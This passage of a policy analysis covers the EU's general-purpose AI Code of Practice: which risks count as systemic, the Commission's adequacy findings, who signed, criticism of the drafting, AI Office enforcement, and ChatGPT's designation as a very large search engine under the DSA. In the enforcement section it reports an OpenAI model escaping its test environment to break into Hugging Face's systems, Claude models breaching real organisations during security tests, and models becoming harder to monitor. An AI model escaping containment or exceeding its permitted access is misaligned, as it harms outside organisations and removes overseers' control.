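The wording makes practical sense because a duty on a handful of firms does the most good where those firms control access to the dangerous capability. If one of the few companies with a frontier model withholds it, fewer people can get expert help with a pathogen, because weaker models can't provide the same help. If the same company blocks fake nudes, someone who wants them can turn to a smaller image generator. This reasoning is weaker for risks that depend on a model's reach. A tool built into an app that millions of people already use will attract users who would never install an image generator, and Recital 110 treats systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

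The December draft also gave practical criteria for the compulsory list: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, model providers should be able to assess it meaningfully, and some existing work should show that assessment is possible. Weapons and cyberattacks easily meet these criteria, since leading developers were already testing for them. Intimate images also meet them fairly well. The joint letter quotes the International AI Safety Report, which counts these images among the well-established harms, and cites a hazard taxonomy from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that practical identification is possible. Of the drafters' tests, only specificity keeps these images off the list.

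The drafters also relied on other laws. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critical analysis by CDT Europe, quotes the March draft as saying that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The drafters had in mind the Act's rules on systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital "gatekeepers". Their argument fits content whose legality depends on consent or disputed facts, since a platform or chatbot operator is better placed to assess these than the model's developer.

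The drafters also had to write a code that companies would sign. According to the joint letter, the chairs published an explainer with the March draft in which they defended the approach as a way to make compliance easy, by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The March draft also records complaints from those the drafters consulted, who thought there were too few qualified outside evaluators, worried about trade secrets, and found outcomes harder to forecast than capabilities. The drafters responded with a grace period for finding evaluators, a right to refuse any who would not respect confidentiality, and a narrower duty to forecast.

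Industry was divided over the list itself. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the March draft objected to the compulsory risks, which the company had already criticised in November. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns rather than try to predict the technology years ahead. CDT Europe had similarly complained that the November draft's list favoured speculative dangers over documented ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), by contrast, welcomed the final chapter as a strong incentive for frontier developers to adopt measurably safer practices.

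The drafters did not treat the list as a full statement of companies' legal duties. Under the preamble to the March draft, signatories recognise that a gap in the code does not absolve them of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This answers the charge that the code excuses companies from other systemic risks, but it does not help when the drafters left a risk out because they think it is not systemic.

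### Do other laws cover the rest?

CDT Europe tested the claim about other laws one statute at a time. To illustrate its analysis, suppose a company with two million European users runs a photo-editing app on a frontier model that it rents from a developer, and the app turns out to generate fake nude images of people in photos.

The app is far too small for the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks, which binds only designated services. The developer could have a hundred such customers and still not be bound, because the duty would apply only if it ran a designated platform or search engine with the model built in. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026, but its designation does not extend to every company that builds on the same models. CDT Europe also cites an early review of the first DSA risk reports, which found that platforms had focused on risks from their users' posts at the expense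 of risks from the design of their own services.

The AI Act's rules for systems offer limited help, since a photo editor is usually not a high-risk use. CDT Europe notes that even the maker of a high-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants, must manage only those risks to fundamental rights that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or through technical information. If the underlying model is biased, the product's maker may be unable to fix it. The model's developer can fix it, but the product rules do not apply to the developer.

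In CDT Europe's view, the March draft made this worse because it let developers keep relevant information from their customers. Developers had to record how they looked for abuse material, personal data or bias in their training data, but they did not have to share those records. A company that builds an app on the model therefore takes on the risk without knowing what the developer has checked.

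The GDPR applies to many models that contain personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether a given model contains such data, and developers have wide discretion over safeguards. The Digital Markets Act binds only designated gatekeepers, and CDT Europe found no duty in it to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The analysis mainly argues, convincingly, that none of these laws requires the developer of a rented model to test it for such harms before release. It somewhat understates the rest of the law. Criminal law and civil claims still apply to the people who make and share the images, and every host must act on notices under the DSA. The 2026 prohibitions on AI systems designed to make intimate or abuse imagery now also fill part of the gap, but they apply to systems rather than models and cover only those two kinds of content.

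The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Its director argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine rather than certify every vehicle built around it. The comparison works well for faults that arise in training, such as bias or a model that has learned from abuse images. It works less well for the many content harms that depend on a user with bad intentions, because a car with a safe engine can still be used to commit a crime.

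### How specific is "specific"?

Critics, including the Act's parliamentary negotiators, also argued that the drafters had misread the definition. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries* reports that seven members of the European Parliament wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, alarmed that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". All seven were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act, the members who led the negotiations for the Parliament and its political groups. The joint letter cites a legislators' letter published on 25 March 2025 and says that the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the national governments, also signed it.

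The drafters treat a risk as systemic only if it arises from, or grows with, the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. Critics think it is enough that a model with such capabilities poses the risk on a large scale, even if weaker models pose it too. CDT Europe argues that the Act already uses a threshold to select the models, and that the drafters added a second filter for the risks. It notes that Recital 111 describes thresholds as strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The joint letter reports the legislators' view that a risk is significant because of its reach or its foreseeable negative effects, and that this definition needs no further narrowing.

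The AI Act's wording favours the drafters' reading. The phrase the legislators relied on explains why a risk's impact is significant. It follows the requirement that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the legislators' looser reading would make almost redundant. Their recollection carries political weight, but they wrote a year after the Parliament voted, and courts interpret the text it adopted.

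The context favors the critics, because Recital 110 would be hard to explain if illegal or discriminatory content could never be a systemic risk. The AI Office was also cautious about letting the drafters decide. In an information box in the December draft, it noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the code, and that the list of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines.

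Even on the strict reading, each risk has to be judged on its own evidence, and the evidence on discrimination and privacy makes the drafters' list look less well supported. CDT Europe cites research finding that larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. Its comments on the November draft cite a study in which larger models memorised more of their training data, which may include personal information. If those findings hold for today's models, there is a fair case that discrimination and privacy risks are specific to advanced capabilities. Their removal or absence from the compulsory list would then need a better justification than the general principle.

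The critics show that the harms from intimate images and child abuse material arise in the model, through its training data and fine-tuning, and are widespread, but not that they grow as models become more capable. A harm can come from a model without being specific to the most advanced ones. If the code had adopted the critics' position, frontier developers would have had to test for fake sexual images, while the provider of a small image generator would still have had only the basic duties.

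## How regulators and critics judged the code's adequacy

Thirteen experts wrote the code, but it could have legal effect only if the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed it favourably under Article 56 of the AI Act.

### The test in Article 56

The AI Office and the Board must assess whether a code covers the basic duties of every provider in Article 53 and the obligations in Article 55, and publish their assessment of its adequacy. Under Article 56, a code should identify the types and sources of systemic risk at EU level and contain measures for managing them, in proportion to their severity and likelihood. It should set clear objectives, with performance indicators "as appropriate", and signatories should report regularly on their progress. It should also take account of the interests of all interested parties, including "affected persons".

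Most of this test compares the code's text with the AI Act's, so a reviewer could confirm that the code covers every duty in Article 55 without asking whether its measures make any model safer.

The assessment could have led to three results:

- If the AI Office and the Board found the code adequate, providers that signed it could rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.
- The Commission could then go further and give the code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, on which a committee of member states votes. The Act does not explain what this changes. It might make the code the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that never signed.
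- If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies that feared stricter rules therefore had a reason to cooperate.

A positive assessment gives a signatory less legal protection than a *harmonised standard* would. European standards bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one enjoys a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code creates no such presumption, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory breached Article 55 if it followed the code's procedure, concluded that fake sexual images are not a systemic risk, and did nothing more about them.

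Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, will mainly check whether they keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information.

### The opinions of 1 August 2025

The Commission published its opinion three weeks after the final text and one day before the duties took effect. It concluded that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in both articles, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. It found that the objectives were clear, the twelve commitments fitted the legal framework, and companies had practical tools for meeting them, such as a standard form for documenting a model. The AI Board also found the code adequate,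 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, which lists technical documentation and serious incident reporting among the subjects covered.

The Commission acknowledged that the code has no formal performance indicators, although the December 2024 draft had attached them to its commitments, but it considered the signatories' reporting commitments sufficient for now. This concession matters because without indicators there is no agreed definition of failure. A signatory could, for example, file every report on time while its model became easier to misuse.

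The Commission asked for no change to how the code treats risks outside the four compulsory ones. It counted the appendices on types of risk among the code's practical tools, and by finding the code adequate it accepted the division between compulsory and other risks as a way to cover Article 55. But it did not approve in advance any provider's decision to leave out a particular risk. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A provider that had dismissed all threats to fundamental rights as non-systemic would have to explain why.

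The Commission can still reassess the code's adequacy, issue further guidance or call for revisions. The AI Office is to monitor how the code works and coordinate an update at least every two years. The first update is due by the summer of 2027, though new technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could bring it forward. The Commission added that signing the code does not replace a company's other duties under EU law, particularly on copyright.

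The positive opinions of the AI Office and the Board are good evidence that the code matches the statute, but weaker evidence that a sceptical outsider would have accepted it. The AI Office had organised the drafting, selected the chairs and given them legal advice before it assessed the result. It could hardly have been surprised by the text, and rejecting it would have meant admitting that ten months of its own work had failed. The Board was more independent, but it set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun. National regulators had no influence, probably because none was yet operating.

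### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The Act expressly provides only for the reverse case, in which the provider of a less advanced model signs up to the basic duties and leaves out the ones on systemic risk. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway, and now treats the three chapters much like three separate codes. That makes it easier to sign something, and it lets a company choose the parts that suit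 it.

### Did the code cover the right harms?

Several critics concluded that the code would not prevent the harms they worked on. They were free to judge it by that standard rather than by whether it matched the statute.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, it left because of the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the industry's "overwhelming influence". RSF was worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, as saying the code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against AI's proven dangers to reliable information.

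Taken literally, RSF's criticism was too strong. The third draft already required providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which would have included whether a model could run a large propaganda campaign. But RSF was right that the definition of manipulation does not cover a chatbot that misreports the news to millions of people without anyone intending to deceive them. The final text requires providers to consider false content when they look for further risks, but it does not require them to make a chatbot's answers about the news more accurate.

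Copyright holders were just as dissatisfied with the code, which also has to cover Article 53. The European Federation of Journalists joined a coalition of European creators that rejected the outcome on 30 July 2025, two days before the Commission approved the code. The German journalists' union DJV complained that rights holders did not get the tool against unfair AI practices they had expected.

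Others thought the final version much better than the third draft, published in March. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed its wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The organisation's members include AI companies as well as academics and charities, so its approval is weaker evidence than that of a body with no industry members. The response of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, is better evidence because it had protested against the March draft. In WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), its policy manager Bruna Martins dos Santos called the final text "more balanced" than the earlier drafts, but remained concerned that private companies' interests had come before civil society's requests for stronger rights protections. WITNESS had called the March draft narrow and easy to circumvent, and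 it praised the final text's clearer approach to systemic risk.

### Can outsiders check it?

WITNESS also regretted that the code lacked a "more robust third‑party evaluation requirement", though it welcomed independent testing of the most capable models. The code requires outside testing but allows exceptions, including one for a provider that has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The March draft had already moved away from outside evaluation as the default, and WITNESS wanted that default restored.

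The public can check very little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, complained that the third draft required providers to publish only their contact details, while publishing anything informative about data, models or governance was optional. WITNESS later praised the final code for "publicly accessible documentation" of model architecture and design choices, but this seems to be a misreading, because providers give that documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. All providers must publish a summary of their training content, but that duty comes from the Act itself.

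Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Some secrecy makes sense, because a full report on a model's weaknesses in biology could help an attacker. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a company's reasons for not treating discrimination or fake nudes as systemic risks. Researchers need to read those reasons to do useful work on them, but the code gives them no right to see them.

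### Was the drafting fair?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made the most detailed case against the process at the end of April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. It makes three charges, and the evidence for them varies.

Critics' first complaint was unequal access. More than a thousand people and organisations applied to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly four hundred organisations. Only model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies invited, nearly half the list, were American. Everyone else joined crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil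 society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. A participant from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

The European Commission had itself announced the workshops, on the grounds that providers were the code's main addressees. Article 56 partly supports this reasoning, because it lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code while other groups "may support the process". Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports the Commission's reply that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend. Google had told the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers,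 which is true in terms of the number of participants.

The second charge is that companies influenced the text. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in lobby papers to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft made that change. It also softened the second draft's rules on copyright. For example, a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" became a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

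The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same paper, but not that their lobbying caused the change. The drafters had their own legal argument for a shorter list, based on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The companies also did not win every argument: they objected to outside evaluation, and the code kept a version of it. The case for influence is stronger on copyright, because insiders described the industry's resistance there as far greater than on anything else, and the text changed at several of the disputed points.

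The third charge is about the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. According to insiders, they organised meetings and reviewed or summarised the participants' written comments. Wavestone won a contract in 2023 to help deploy Microsoft's Copilot assistant in French companies, and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of several American technology companies, had bought Intellera. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members.

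Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but politically problematic. In June 2025 the groups took their case to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The charge would be far more serious if there were evidence that a summary had omitted or distorted critical comments, but the investigation gives no example.

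There was also a practical reason to give providers special treatment, because a voluntary code is useless if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke", one civil society representative told the investigators. RSF left rather than endorse special treatment in exchange for signatures. Other groups stayed because they feared the minimum standards would fall further without them.

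### The industry's opposite complaint

Companies claimed that the code demanded too much. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft also argued in their papers that the requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

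The complaint that the code is not really voluntary fails formally, because a company can decline to sign and comply in another way, but it has some force in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and who has therefore seen the process from their side, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Office uses the chapters to judge companies that rejected them, the code is a benchmark for all providers.

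Outside evaluation is one example of the dispute. Article 55 requires testing but does not say who should do it, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The code makes outside testing the default for risky new models. Meta could reasonably argue that legislators never required this. The drafters could answer that Article 55 also demands state-of-the-art methods, and that a company's own testing may not meet that standard for its most dangerous models.

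Companies and campaigners each accused the drafters of rewriting the Act, in opposite directions. The companies objected to the burden of the procedures and the campaigners to the choice of risks. Both objections could be correct, so criticism from both sides doesn't prove that the drafters got the balance right.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not compel compliance until 2 August 2026. During the first year it received information from providers and held what the European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its "first tool of choice". If they are not enough, the Office can demand information, gain access to a model to run its own evaluation, and order a provider to reduce risks. Its most severe measures are orders to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever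 is higher.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft by humans or by an AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A second set of requests, on copyright, went to companies that had not published their training summaries or had ignored informal questions, more than 30 in all according to Euractiv.

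In October Virkkunen put the number of companies at about ten for the safety requests and about 20 for copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and that the Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. If the AI Office insists that companies follow this guidance, WITNESS could get part of the stronger evaluation requirement it found lacking in the code, without the code being amended.

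Incidents have largely shaped regulators' questions. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before enforcement began, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

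Virkkunen told reporters in October that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity. She did not mention discrimination, abuse material or intimate images when she described the safety requests. This priority is defensible after a summer of break-ins, but it means nobody outside the Commission knows how the AI Office would treat a provider that had decided such content was not a systemic risk.

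People harmed by AI-generated content cannot easily make regulators examine whether a developer met its obligations for the underlying model. Help Net Security explains that the Commission's public complaint tool excludes model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. A woman depicted in an AI-generated intimate image could use the tool to report a chatbot that the AI Office supervises, for example under the new ban on systems designed to make such images, but not to complain that the developer had failed to assess its model. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel, and the provider's own staff can report it anonymously through another. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint from a downstream company can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. Such a company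 may hesitate to report a supplier its product depends on.

Capacity is the other constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics were attacking the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November Pour Demain, two other organisations and a group of researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to use its full range of powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers'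 own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Much of what the public knows about compliance also comes from the companies. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such a document helps readers find the relevant policies but cannot show whether the company follows them. The Model Reports that might show this go to the AI Office.

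The three chapters of the July 2025 code were still the benchmark when Mätzler wrote in December 2026. Uuk's account of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November covers autonomous vehicles, AI literacy and the Board's rules of procedure, but no revision of the code. The update due in 2027 will be the first formal opportunity to add performance indicators or change the list of compulsory risks.

### Two other EU codes

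The EU has approved two other voluntary codes that bear on AI-generated content. "Adequate" means something different for each.

| Code | What the Commission assessed | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (2025) | Whether it covers Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | The AI Office, mostly from providers' confidential reports |
| Disinformation (DSA, 2025) | Whether it has clear objectives, indicators and reporting, and regard for everyone's interests | Independent auditors every year, for very large services |
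| Marking AI-generated content (2026) | Whether it covers Article 50 of the AI Act and helps companies apply it | Regulators, and anyone with a tool that can read the marks |

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began as a voluntary agreement between platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers. The Commission and the board of national DSA regulators endorsed it in February 2025, and it became a code under the DSA that July. Signatories promise measures such as cutting off advertising money for disinformation and acting against fake accounts. They can choose which commitments to accept, and X left the code in 2023.

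A very large platform that signs a DSA code must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it kept its commitments. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The general-purpose AI code has no comparable audit, because its outside evaluators test a model and do not check whether the company kept its commitments. But the DSA audit has the same weakness as any code that lets signatories choose their commitments, since an auditor cannot fault a platform for a commitment it declined to make.

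The duties that the marking code supports apply whether or not a company signs it. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks in their output, and businesses that publish deepfakes must label them. These duties began on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for certain systems already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules*. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August. In its opinion of 8 July, quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" these obligations, but again warned that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

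The marking duty falls on the company that provides the generator, but it helps platforms moderate. The man who made the fake image of his former colleague would not have to label it, because the labelling duty does not bind private individuals. But the company whose chatbot he used must mark the file, so a social network that reads the mark can tell at upload that the picture is synthetic. The mark does not show whether the woman consented, so somebody still has to judge the picture itself. The mark will also be missing if he ran a downloaded model and switched the marking off. WITNESS listed requirements for such open-weight models among the gaps in the code's second draft.

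## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine*, making it the first chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI must now follow rules that legislators wrote for services that rank other people's pages, although ChatGPT writes its own answers.

### How a chatbot became a search engine

Online platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's web search features. It reported 11.2 million average monthly users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the DSA's threshold of 45 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By October 2025 the figure was 120.4 million. When the Commission decided, the latest figure was 159.1 million,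 for the six months to 31 March 2026, Search Engine Journal reports. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September.

It was harder to decide whether a service that writes answers is a search engine. Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (2025) quotes Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, who thought that only some of ChatGPT's features were search in a strict sense. He wanted regulators to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver "elaborated answers", even when those answers start from a search. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional reading of the definition, under which a service that synthesises answers can still be a search engine.

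The best textual support for the functional reading is in the preamble to the AI Act. *Recital 119*, as reproduced by the European Commission, covers AI systems that companies use to provide search engines. It gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output. A recital to one law cannot amend the definition in another, but the same legislature adopted both laws, so Barata's distinction is hard to maintain for answers that draw on a live search. The recital does not support the functional reading for answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

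In its short published reasoning, the Commission says ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine, according to the statement in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI did not contest this, as Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). It had little reason to, because its own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out. The classification may also benefit the company. In July the Commission decided under the Digital Markets Act that Google must share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots can qualify if they meet that law's definition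 of a search engine.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* gives the end of December, which is four months from 31 August. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was preparing to meet the extra requirements. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Until the deadline, only the DSA's general duties bind ChatGPT, so what follows is about how the stricter duties could work.

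### Assessing and reducing risks

Article 34, written with platforms and search engines in mind, requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", or from the way people use it. The company must do this by the day the duties begin, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

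A social network can assess risk by examining how its recommender spreads users' posts. ChatGPT has no such posts to trace, so its risk is the rate of bad answers multiplied by the number of people who ask. Suppose that in the month before an election, 1% of ChatGPT's 185.6 million search users ask how to vote, and 2% of the answers contain a wrong rule or date. About 37,000 people would get bad advice. Because nothing would go viral and none of them would see the others' answers, OpenAI could find the problem only by testing for it.

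Vermeulen and Lemoine also identify a risk to media pluralism, which Article 34 expressly mentions, because ChatGPT's choice of which publishers to cite affects who gets readers. A source that ChatGPT leaves out of an answer gets no visitors from it, whereas even the eighth link on a search results page may attract a few. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the DSA's data rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites in this way.

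These questions require different tests from the ones AI companies usually run. Vermeulen told Jahangir that current benchmarks cover narrow risks such as bias or deception, and that OpenAI could not pass with "a simple copy/paste job". He advises on this kind of compliance, so he may have an interest in making it sound demanding. But a bias benchmark would not show whether ChatGPT gives users the wrong voting dates.

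Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks that the company has found. A search engine can rank a doubtful page lower, but ChatGPT either uses a source in its answer or leaves it out. In the election example, OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse questions about voting and link to the electoral authority. That would prevent the 2% of answers that were wrong but also the 98% that were right, and some people would not follow the link. OpenAI could instead restrict the sources for such questions to official sites, which seems better for voting rules but would be a poor policy for questions about the candidates. The DSA sets no acceptable error rate, and no other chatbot has been through the process, so the Commission will have little to compare OpenAI's choices with.

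OpenAI's page already links to a form for reporting illegal content, which the company says it provides under Article 16, the notice-and-action rule. Scholars still dispute whether the rule covers generated answers, but the form settles a small part of that question in practice, at least for users. It is less clear how the form helps the builder in the earlier example, who never saw the answer about himself.

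The rule on new functions could matter more than the yearly assessment. Lemoine told Jahangir that it might slow the launch of features in Europe if companies do not plan for it. Article 34 does not mention new models, but replacing the model behind ChatGPT changes every answer, so it would be odd if a new model could not trigger an assessment when a new button could. If new models are covered, OpenAI would have to examine content risks before each major model went into ChatGPT. The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires this only if the provider itself finds those risks systemic.

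### Auditors and researchers

Every year an independent auditor must check whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes. An auditor can check a ranked list by repeating a query and comparing the results, but checking ChatGPT would take hundreds of runs for every wording. OpenAI may also have changed the model by the time the audit report is ready. An auditor would probably learn more by examining OpenAI's own testing, including which languages it sampled, whether it tried long conversations, and what it did about the failures it found.

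Article 42 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a company to publish its risk assessment, its countermeasures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. If the first audit takes a full year, OpenAI's first assessment may not become public until spring 2028. The company may cut confidential passages from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete version and justify the cuts.

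The label "search engine" also affects what OpenAI must report under Article 42. Very large platforms must publish how many people they employ to moderate content in each EU language, and those people's qualifications. This requirement does not cover search engines, so OpenAI can leave the figures out of its twice-yearly transparency reports. This gap matters because ChatGPT's safeguards may work less well in smaller languages.

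Article 40 lets researchers request data, whereas the AI Act gives them no right to it. They apply to a national regulator, and for OpenAI the Irish regulator makes the final decision on vetting them. They could ask for data on which sites ChatGPT cites on a political topic or how often it refuses a question. The conversations themselves would be the most informative data, but they are also the most private. Olaizola Rosenblat describes the opposite problem at the gaming platform Roblox, where much of what researchers would need, such as live voice chat, is not stored for long.

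A separate rule lets unvetted researchers collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service's interface. That includes millions of posts on a social network but very little on ChatGPT, perhaps the custom GPTs that users have published, because ChatGPT's answers appear in private chats.

Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, asked whether researchers could demand training data or model weights (the parameters set during training) when they need them to identify a risk. Researchers seem unlikely to get the weights, because Article 40 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and the security of the service when it sets the conditions for sharing data, and because they can answer most questions about ChatGPT's behaviour by running prompts. A request for part of the training data is more plausible, for instance to find out why ChatGPT favours some newspapers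 over others.

### Memory and the non-profiling option

Article 38 requires designated services that use recommender systems to offer at least one option not based on *profiling*, which broadly means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A social network can comply by offering a feed in date order.

The rules for recommender systems are harder to apply to ChatGPT. When it searches, an algorithm selects the sources to fetch, use and cite, which resembles a recommender. But the user gets a single text, and Olaizola Rosenblat observes that this makes it less obvious what the system has prioritised. She argues that ChatGPT's memory, which uses information from a user's earlier sessions to shape later answers, should count as profiling. A user who switches memory off and opens a "temporary chat" might then have the option without profiling that the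 law requires.

She concedes that, even with her solution, a single session can reveal just as much. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she is a nurse, sleeps badly and votes Green, and then asks what to think of a hospital strike. Even with memory off, these facts can influence which sources ChatGPT picks and how it frames the dispute.

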